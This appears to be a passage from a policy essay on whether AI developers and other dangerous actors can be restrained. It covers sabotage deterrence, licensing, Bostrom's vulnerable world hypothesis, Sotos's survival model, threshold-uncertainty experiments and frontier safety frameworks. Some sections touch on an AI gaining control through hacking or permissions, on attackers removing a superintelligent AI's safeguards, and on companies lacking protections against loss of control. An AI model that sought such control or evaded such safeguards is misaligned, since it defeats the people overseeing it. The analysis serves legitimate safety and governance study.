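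In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that states would share the necessary beliefs. Each would have to take superintelligence seriously before it existed, and believe that its rivals did too and would act. States often fail to act even on clearer threats. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also questions how much a few months of sabotage would achieve.

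Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage would slow AI progress but not stop it for good. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge data centres that rivals could find and attack. If security improved enough to defeat hackers and spies, rivals would have only missiles left, and a strike based on a mistake could start a nuclear war. They accept that an AI race could also cause a nuclear war, and do not say which is more likely to.

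The trigger for an attack is also unclear. AI improves gradually, so a leader could advance in steps too small to provoke anyone. Delaney replies that a vague limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably send more if it knew nobody would. Small attacks could also show where the limit lies before anyone used missiles.

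Some measures that would make sabotage safer have drawbacks. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and imperfect cybersecurity, so that rivals can use hackers instead of missiles. But weak security would also let thieves copy the most dangerous models. Sabotage might be most useful for gaining time to reach an agreement that both sides could verify.

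### Preventing the step

Governments can lawfully prevent dangerous steps in their own countries by requiring a licence before a developer trains or releases a powerful system, and by sending inspectors to check that it has one. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compared such rules with lawsuits after an accident. The case for rules is stronger when those who cause harm could not pay for it or might never be sued, but weaker when regulators know less about the risk than the people creating it, which favours lawsuits. All of these conditions apply to advanced AI, so the case for regulation is strong, but regulators may find it hard to do well.

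Prevention can still work when a developer has too much to gain for penalties to deter it. Suppose such a developer attempts a step with a 10% chance of disaster every year. With penalties alone, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 65%. If inspectors stop nine out of ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, no matter how large the gain is. The developer could not just pay a fine and carry on, although with more to gain it would presumably try harder to get past the inspectors.

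Prevention can therefore restrain a developer that doesn't mind penalties or knows how to escape them. It fails if the developer is already too strong to stop, so governments need the power to intervene before that point. It also fails if regulators approve a dangerous step by mistake. Wrongly approving one dangerous step in ten would have the same effect as missing one attempt in ten.

The safety audits promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence could help outsiders see a dangerous step coming, but they might still be unable to stop it. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company could abandon them once it had enough to gain, which gives the accord a deterrence threshold of its own. A licensing law would avoid this threshold if the government could cut off the computing power of anyone who ignored the law.

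There is no world government to issue licences to countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want international agreements with verification, to check whether countries comply, and enforcement, to penalise those that don't. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point but find few concrete proposals for strong enough enforcement. Because sanctions are penalties, a country with enough to gain could decide to accept them.

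### Weaker principals and abler agents

People already restrain institutions far more capable than any individual. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, gives the examples of states and large corporations, which people have mostly managed to steer to their own benefit. But Bowkis also observes that people do this by using one powerful institution against another, as when the European Union passes laws to control social media companies. These examples give some reason to hope that a strong government can restrain a strong company, but less reason to hope that anyone can restrain a developer stronger than any government.

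Economists study a related question in their work on principals and agents. A principal, such as a patient, relies on an agent, such as a surgeon, who knows more and may want something different. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that this research gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from more intelligent agents. People often hire experts who are much more capable than they are, and usually lose only a limited amount to the experts' self-interest.

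Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that economists' models rarely include an agent far more capable than its principal and usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. A patient can sue a surgeon because courts are stronger than both. The strong claim is that no court would be stronger than the developer, so research that assumes enforceable contracts cannot refute it. Hanson's argument is more persuasive about developers still subject to the law. Carlier and Davidson also point out that the worst AI scenarios involve actions the principal never thought of, which the models seldom cover.

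### Intelligence without access

An extremely intelligent AI may still lack the means to do much damage. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence (I) from knowledge (K) and control (C). Control covers everything an agent can do with its permissions, tools and physical access. Luuk gives each a value between 0 and 1 and combines them as

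competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

An agent with no control has zero competence, however intelligent it is. An agent with perfect intelligence, half of the relevant knowledge and a tenth of the possible control has a competence of 0.2. Halving its intelligence would reduce this only to 0.175, while halving its control would reduce it to 0.1. The formula is a simple way to express Luuk's view, but nobody has measured these quantities in real systems.

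Luuk also simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one idea after another. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best available idea, but its tests take just as long. An agent that picks the best idea 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. It was 8.6 times as fast in a simulated digital task, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the possible steps required slow authorisation, because both agents had to wait. Physical experiments slowed all the agents. Even one that always picked the best idea took about 95 times as long in the simulated physical task as in the digital one.

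The ceiling on speed follows from Luuk's assumptions that the simulated agents cannot invent a quicker test or trick someone into granting permission. Luuk treats hacking as a way of gaining control, so the results show why guarding permissions matters, but not that anyone can guard them against a much more intelligent system. Luuk also accepts that the protection is weaker where everything happens on computers, since tests there are fast. In some places, a dangerous machine may already exist, with only a narrow set of permissions as protection.

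This objection is stronger against an AI acting alone than against its developer. A company already has money, staff and laboratories, and its customers may give its AI access to their systems. A state may have nuclear weapons. Better AI would add intelligence to the great deal of knowledge and control they already have.

### How much of the claim survives

No level of capability by itself puts a developer beyond restraint, because that also depends on how capable others are and whether the developer still needs them. Even when penalties are limited, a developer can still be restrained if someone can see a dangerous step coming and is able and willing to stop it.

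None of these objections refutes the narrower claim that a developer would be beyond restraint if it had a large enough lead and no longer needed anyone else's chips, electricity or permission. Sabotage and slow authorisation could delay that point, perhaps by months or years, but neither rules it out. People's control over states and corporations doesn't rule it out either, because that control relies on other bodies of similar strength.

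How likely a developer is to grow beyond restraint depends on facts that nobody yet knows. AI research might speed up enough to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, or rivals might keep catching up. Better AI might help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Governments might not recognise the danger while developers still depend on them, and even if they do, they might be unwilling to act.

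## When many actors become capable

Governments could restrain the leading developer and still face a growing number of other capable ones. Techniques spread and equipment gets cheaper, so many companies may soon be able to build what only one can build today. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, whether it happens depends on the least restrained company.

The developer in the running example, with $1 trillion to lose, goes ahead only for a gain above $100 billion. A start-up with $10 billion to lose would take the same step for any gain above $1 billion, and the larger company's caution would not stop it.

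More actors add danger even if they all mean well, because some will misjudge the risk. Suppose a step is too dangerous to take, and each capable developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one developer, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

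### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nuclear weapons could have been easy for many actors to make. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so only nine states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation, and some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

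Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally within their borders. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Finally, people and states have a wide range of motives. Most care a good deal about money, power or comfort, but a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

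Nuclear weapons that were easy to build would create a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction is so easy that the residual (the few actors who would choose it) is enough to cause it. The more damage each attack does, the less easy it has to be. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

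In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have an incentive to use destructive power. During the Cold War, each superpower had missiles on submarines that the other could not expect to find, so a first strike would have brought retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, so fear of the other side could have led to war. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence, like those described earlier, could create the same kind of vulnerability.

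Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen thinks many people who work on advanced technology assume this without arguing for it.

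### Sotos's model

A simple model shows how fast small risks add up. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a paper first posted in 2017, supposes that E independent actors can each end civilization, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that civilization survives for y years is

survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Suppose there are 1,000 such actors and P is 1 in 100,000. Each actor would wait 100,000 years on average before acting, but together they create a 1% chance of disaster every year. At that rate, civilization has an even chance of surviving for 69 years.

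| Capable actors | Chance of disaster each year | Years until survival is an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 69,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.7 |

To estimate how many people might eventually have this ability, Sotos counted the people who had written scientific articles on genetic techniques. About 180,000 had written at least five between 2008 and 2015, although far fewer were engineering organisms. If 10,000 people gained the ability and each had a 1 in 10 million chance a year of using it, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a 50% chance of ending within about 700. With a million capable people, keeping the ten-year risk to 1% would require each person's yearly chance to be below 1 in a billion, which Sotos thinks human nature may not allow.

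The paper puts humanity's median survival time at decades to centuries. It also offers the model as a reason astronomers have found no other civilizations, since only about one in 10^24 would last 80 times the median. These results depend heavily on P, which nobody has measured. The count of authors indicates how many people might have the skill, but not how many would misuse it.

The basic model also assumes that E and P never change, that the actors don't influence one another, and that the first attempt always succeeds. E includes only actors who can both make and deliver a weapon. P covers accidents and folly as well as malice.

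Giving every actor the same P obscures how much risk a single actor can add. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, starts with 3,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilization, which gives a median survival time of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P shortens this by only 28 days. But if the superintelligence had a 5% chance a year, it would add as much risk as 50,000 people, and the median would fall to about 13 years. Sotos argues that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern because so many people may soon be able to end civilization. That conclusion is much weaker if few people have the ability, or if the superintelligence is far less restrained than they are.

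### When the number of actors grows

Sotos also lets E grow by a fixed percentage each year. If r is the growth rate and M is the median survival time with a constant E, the new median is

ln(1 + r × M) ÷ r

The table starts with 1,000 actors. The last column makes each of them ten times less likely to act.

| Growth in the number of actors | Median survival if P is 1 in 100,000 | Median survival if P is 1 in a million |
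|---|---|---|
| None | 69 years | 693 years |
| 2% a year | 43 years | 135 years |
| 10% a year | 21 years | 43 years |
| Doubling every year | 5.6 years | 8.9 years |

With a fixed number of actors, ten times as much restraint makes civilization last ten times as long. If the number of actors doubles every year, the same restraint adds only 3.3 years. Raising the penalty limit by a fixed amount had a similarly limited effect when the gain kept doubling. To keep the yearly risk constant, P would have to fall as fast as E rises. Sotos warns that exponential growth in E soon becomes absurd, so the formula is useful only over short periods.

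### People whom penalties cannot reach

Penalties can lower P for actors who have something to lose. But some actors want the disaster itself, and those who are ready to die have little left to lose. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator.

Suppose 999 of the 1,000 actors respond to penalties and together bring a 1% chance of disaster each year. The last one has a 1% chance each year of causing one whatever the penalty. The median survival time is then 35 years. Penalties that halved the risk from the 999 would raise the median to 46 years, and penalties that removed their risk completely would raise it to 69, the most that any penalty could achieve.

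The number of people who cannot be deterred also tends to grow with the number of capable people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. At exactly one in a million, a random group of 1,000 people would have a 0.1% chance of including such a person, but a group of three million would have a 95% chance. People who acquire a dangerous skill are not a random group, though. Years of training may put off some who are unstable, while other people may seek out the skill to misuse it.

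Reducing the number of would-be attackers may help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

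In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the number of dangerous people doubles the median survival time. Bostrom asks whether devastation would happen at all, while Sotos asks how long it would take. If a single attacker is enough to cause devastation, such a reduction probably won't prevent it, but it could give people more time to build defences.

### Rare intent and scarce skill

The main objection to these calculations is that people who want to destroy everything are rare and seldom competent. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, found that the ambitions of such groups have far exceeded their abilities. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people and injured thousands, but it did not come close to ending civilization.

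Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will want to exterminate humanity. But this would be much harder for a lone individual than for a group, and the members of a group would normally have to share the aim. Few ideologies could unite people around exterminating humanity. The most plausible are beliefs that a better world will follow the destruction of this one, extreme forms of environmentalism, and the view that ending all life is justified because it would end all suffering.

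If lack of skill meant that only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median survival time in the example with 1,000 actors would rise from 69 years to 6,900. Much of the skill needed is tacit knowledge, which people gain through years of practice and cannot learn from a manual. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term.

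The reply is that technology can reduce the skill required. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this deskilling, and note that teams of school and university students now enter genetic engineering competitions with work that only experts could have done several years earlier. Sotos points out that software can also spread expertise. AI has become much more capable since Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023, so their estimate may be out of date. An AI that could guide a beginner through practical difficulties would weaken the objection more than one that only supplied facts.

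Attackers might also need less skill to sabotage protections than to build weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of removing the safeguards around a superintelligent AI. This would still require technical understanding, and it would cause existential harm only if the AI was dangerous without those safeguards.

Looking only for people who want the world to end would miss others who could cause a catastrophe. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, recommends combining the study of those who intend catastrophe with Luke Kemp's "Agents of Doom" approach, which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. A company that caused a disaster while pursuing profit would be as dangerous as a cult that intended one, and would probably have more money and better staff.

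### Defences and connections between actors

Defenders have an advantage because they outnumber attackers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that large organisations usually get new technology before small ones. Since most people don't want to harm others, groups that do tend to be small, so they have to attack with older tools than the defenders have. Faster progress could even help defenders, because a group that stayed ten years behind would then be further behind in capability.

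In Sotos's model, a good enough defence removes an attacker from E, and the risk would stop if E fell to zero. But Sotos doubts that E would stay at zero, since each new kind of attack might need its own defence. If a million kinds of attack were possible and each took a year to counter, defenders could be catching up for a million years. They would also have to put each defence into use in time. A laboratory might develop a vaccine, for example, but a government might decide too late to distribute it. The advantages that large defenders had in the earlier models of conflict also depend on their covering every opening.

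Assuming that actors are independent probably makes the model too pessimistic for a given E and P. In an extreme case, if the 1,000 actors belonged to ten groups whose members always acted together, there would be only ten independent decisions, and the median survival time would be 6,900 years instead of 69. The risk could be lower still if every member of a group had to agree before it could act. However, a cult selects recruits who are likely to agree, so multiplying the small probabilities for randomly chosen people would underestimate the risk.

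Connections can also raise P. A war or a new ideology could make many actors more dangerous at once, and Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would inspire others. The model leaves out imitation because it ends with the first attack, but imitation would matter for weapons that destroy one city at a time.

### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. The first two seem insufficient. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more promising, but may only delay the danger. Changing people's motives could help with a few powerful states, but would have to reach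 almost everyone to remove the threat from individuals.

Preventive policing would stop people before they could act, including those whom no penalty deters. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

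If such a system stopped 99% of attempts by the 1,000 actors, the median survival time would rise from 69 years to 6,900. But if the number of actors doubled every year, the median would rise only from 5.6 years to 12.2. The system would also raise false alarms. If one person in a million were a real threat, there would be about 8,000 in the world. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real threat.

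Policing within countries would not restrain the countries themselves. A state that could watch all its citizens might still strike first or race to build dangerous AI, and Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may have made past wars worse. Global governance would have to prevent such acts and make every state police its own territory, since a single state that refused could become a base for attackers. Bostrom adds that these powers could take years to build, which may be too slow if a dangerous discovery comes with only days of warning. The world might therefore need to build them before knowing whether they were necessary.

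### A guardian that nobody can restrain

An institution strong enough to overrule every state would itself be beyond restraint. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or special interest that captured it might keep control of it permanently. Surveillance could help a despot crush any opposition. Even a surveillance system that a government built and left switched off would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone would only have to switch it on.

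Sotos's arithmetic applies to the guardian too. If the guardian eliminated the 1,000 actors' combined 1% annual risk but had a 1% chance each year of doing something equally bad itself, the world would be no safer. Having one actor instead of 1,000 helps only if that actor is trustworthy, and if it isn't, nobody would be left to stop it.

Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it works only with permission from several independent bodies. If three bodies each had a 10% chance of approving an abuse, and judged independently, all three would approve it 0.1% of the time. But if each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a necessary action, together they would block 27% of such actions. A ruler who controlled appointments to all three would remove most of the protection.

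Nielsen is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are other ways out. But Nielsen also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that detects catastrophic threats while guaranteeing existing freedoms, and is somewhat encouraged that technology companies seem to have done so little harm given how much they know about their users. This is weak evidence about how a world government would behave, because those companies face courts, competitors and customers who can leave.

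Surveillance could also create more people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual can grow because totalitarianism radicalises people into joining it. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. If surveillance stopped 90% of attempts but made them ten times as common, as many would succeed as before. The novel is not evidence of how strong the effect is, and Ćirković calls for more research.

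Ćirković would rather limit totalitarianism, deradicalise people who might join the residual, and map possible technologies so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. A good map could make policing and bans more precise. But it might also help attackers find dangerous technologies, since, as Bostrom notes, research into risks can produce dangerous information.

Narrower controls would avoid some of these dangers. For example, governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would keep E small without requiring governments to watch everyone. It would work only while the dangerous step needed equipment that few people had, and governments would still have to restrain the companies that controlled that equipment.

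## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Governments and companies can hold back from dangerous steps only if they can tell which steps are dangerous. Most of the models so far assume that they can. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, for example, can wait exactly at the safety threshold because both know where it is. Real developers have to guess, and research on climate treaties suggests that this makes restraint much harder to sustain, even if everyone agrees that a threshold exists.

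### How a known threshold enforces itself

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country cuts too little. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each does better by leaving the effort to others. The economist Scott Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a threshold to this problem. If total cuts fall short of it, every country suffers a catastrophe. Each country's payoff is

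payoff = b × Q − c × q² ÷ 2 − X

where Q is the total of all countries' cuts, q is the country's own cut, b is the benefit it gets from each unit that anyone cuts, and c sets the cost of cutting. X is the loss from the catastrophe, which counts only if Q is below the threshold.

Suppose there are ten countries, b and c are both 1, and the threshold is 120. If nine countries each cut 12, the tenth can avert the catastrophe by cutting 12 too. Without a threshold, it would cut only 1, and its payoff would be 60.5 higher than if it cut 12. So it will cut 12 if the catastrophe would lower its payoff by more than 60.5. If the catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by between 2 and 60.5, the countries would be better off averting it together, but each would be tempted to cut only 1.

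When the loss is large enough, the conflict becomes a coordination problem. A country still won't make a large cut if it expects the others to do nothing, because it cannot reach the threshold alone. But every country prefers that all of them contribute, so a treaty only has to convince each one that the others will. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement, because the prospect of the loss deters countries from breaking it.

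Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment. Six players each had €40, and unless the group gave up €120 in total, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups failed, but the players could not communicate. Barrett argues that a treaty asking each player for €20 would have held. If one player left it, the other five would do best to commit only €84 between them. The player who left could then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and keep €4 on average. Staying in the treaty would have left that player with €20.

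In this theory, countries respond to the average loss, so uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be changes little. But uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually brings back the old conflict. A country that does slightly less than its share makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely, and the saving may be worth the added risk.

### Testing the theory with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to every player. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost about €15. Before deciding how much to contribute,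 each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who gave nothing while the others paid their share would save €6 but lose €15.75, so it made sense to contribute. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each chip in that range cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Including the 5-cent payment, a €1 chip was worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who bought it.

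Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe 18 times out of 20, whether or not they knew exactly how much they stood to lose. Both failures came from a single player who gave far less than promised. Groups that did not know the threshold failed all 20 times. In 16 of those games, the group contributed too little to have any chance of success, and in the other four its chance was at most 20%. These players proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but contributed only about 80.

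The theory also predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. A €1 chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if

€15 ÷ width of the range + €0.05 ≥ €1

so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups of ten students for each.

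| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of success. Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same games and do not confirm it independently.

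### From students to AI developers

The same reasoning could apply to AI. In the running example, suppose a disaster is certain once a developer passes the threshold, and the developer has $1 trillion to lose. If it knows that the next step crosses the threshold, it forgoes any gain below $1 trillion. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps, the next step has a 10% chance of disaster, and the developer takes it for any gain above $100 billion. With a hundred equally likely steps, any gain above $10 billion is enough.

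Larger losses make cooperation more robust. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the range could have been 158 chips wide without undoing cooperation. An AI catastrophe could be so bad that cooperation would survive even great uncertainty. But only a player's own loss counts in this calculation, so the penalty limit restricts how much uncertainty a group of developers can tolerate.

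Students playing once for small sums are a poor guide to how often AI developers would cooperate. There are fewer than ten leading developers, and they deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, which should make cooperation easier. But they have unequal stakes and disagree about whether the danger is near, while the students all had the same stakes and knew the range of possible thresholds. The games are better evidence about incentives, because the theory predicted in advance where cooperation would fail, and people with clear payoffs behaved roughly as predicted. One player in ten was enough to ruin a group that knew the threshold, which is discouraging for any agreement among developers that a single defector could defeat.

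### Warnings that come late

If uncertainty is the problem, a warning that narrows it might restore cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each group had to contribute enough to reach a threshold that averaged $120. Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through.

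| What players knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

Only the precise warning seemed to help, and the rise from 42% to 61% could be chance, since each row covers just ten groups. After that warning, a group could have guaranteed its safety by contributing $22 a person, but only two of the ten did. The groups typically aimed for the middle of the range, $20 a person, which left an even chance of catastrophe.

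A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later experiment with 750 people in groups of five, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. These groups then contributed much more, but only 28% reached 150 after a vague warning and 36% after a precise one. Only 64% of groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150 reached it, although every group with a known threshold of 100 did. The higher threshold required players to give up three quarters of their money, so certainty may not be enough when restraint requires a large sacrifice.

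Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings can be false or fail to appear, and that they tend to come when little time is left to act. AI developers may face the same problem if the clearest evidence of danger comes from systems that are already dangerous.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

In these experiments, everyone received the same warning and had no reason to doubt it. An AI developer is more likely to find evidence of danger in its own unreleased systems, and its rivals may suspect that it is exaggerating to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies two labs in this position, each with a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

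Suspicion weakens a warning. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has found a real danger. The rival would always announce a real danger, but if it had found none, it would still announce one half the time. After hearing a warning, the lab should put the chance of real danger at only one third. If the lab could check the evidence and expose nine out of ten false warnings, it should raise its estimate to 83% after a warning that passed the check.

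The paper finds that a lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in all shared evidence. It also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This makes it harder for a developer far ahead of the others to give a credible warning. It will probably meet new dangers first, but its rivals have no comparable systems in which to look for them.

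The paper also describes a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each lab requires too high a risk before it will act, because it fears losing its place in the race. Suppose each lab would start the safety project at a 20% risk if it were sure that its rival would too, but only at a 60% risk if it had to act alone. If both see convincing evidence of a 40% risk, both may keep racing, although they would prefer to start the project together. Better evidence of the 40% risk wouldn't help, because neither lab doubts it. Each would need a reason to expect the other to act.

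Rivals may find an independent evaluator easier to believe than a competitor, since the evaluator has less reason to exaggerate. When METR assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so rivals would have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

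### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers cannot wait until they know exactly where danger begins, so they choose their own thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds, which mark abilities that require extra safety measures. One such ability is giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon.

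Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it creates more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing a member of the public. The AI Futures Project's proposed risk ceiling of 1% a month, described earlier, comes to about 11% a year. That is over 1,100 times the British limit, for a much greater harm.

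A risk threshold directly addresses what people care about, but someone has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warn that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Capabilities are easier to test. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

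Suppose the acceptable risk of a successful biological attack due to AI is 1 in 10,000 a year, and 20 groups a year would attempt one. To stay within that limit, the AI could raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. Its developer would have to work out which abilities would provide that much help and test for them. Every step of this calculation is uncertain, so even a precise capability threshold can be in the wrong place.

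Koessler and colleagues would treat the computing power used to train a model only as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act does this by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. A developer can measure computing power before training begins, but it is a crude guide to danger.

### What companies commit themselves to

Companies set out their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of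 its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The companies mostly defined their thresholds by capabilities in a few familiar areas of danger, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most committed to almost nothing that would help them find unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they didn't say how to measure terms like "severe" or "acceptable". Many said only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. On losing control of an AI system, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of protections they had.

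Several companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company's rules let it add a little to the risk its rivals already accept, risk can rise steadily towards dangerous levels without any company breaking its own rules.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They are also a year old, and some companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The law may also encourage vagueness. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, which gives the company a reason to avoid making promises that it could be proven to have broken.

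A well-defined capability threshold can also lie far from the point of real danger. Anthropic's mid-July models, for example, may have crossed an early warning threshold even though they were low-risk. An early threshold leaves time to prepare, but a company that crosses several without harm may stop taking them seriously.

### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a threshold that companies could measure more easily. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track their progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model is first trained to guess the next piece of a text, and the higher the probability it gives to the piece that actually follows, the lower its perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is also called the pretraining loss.

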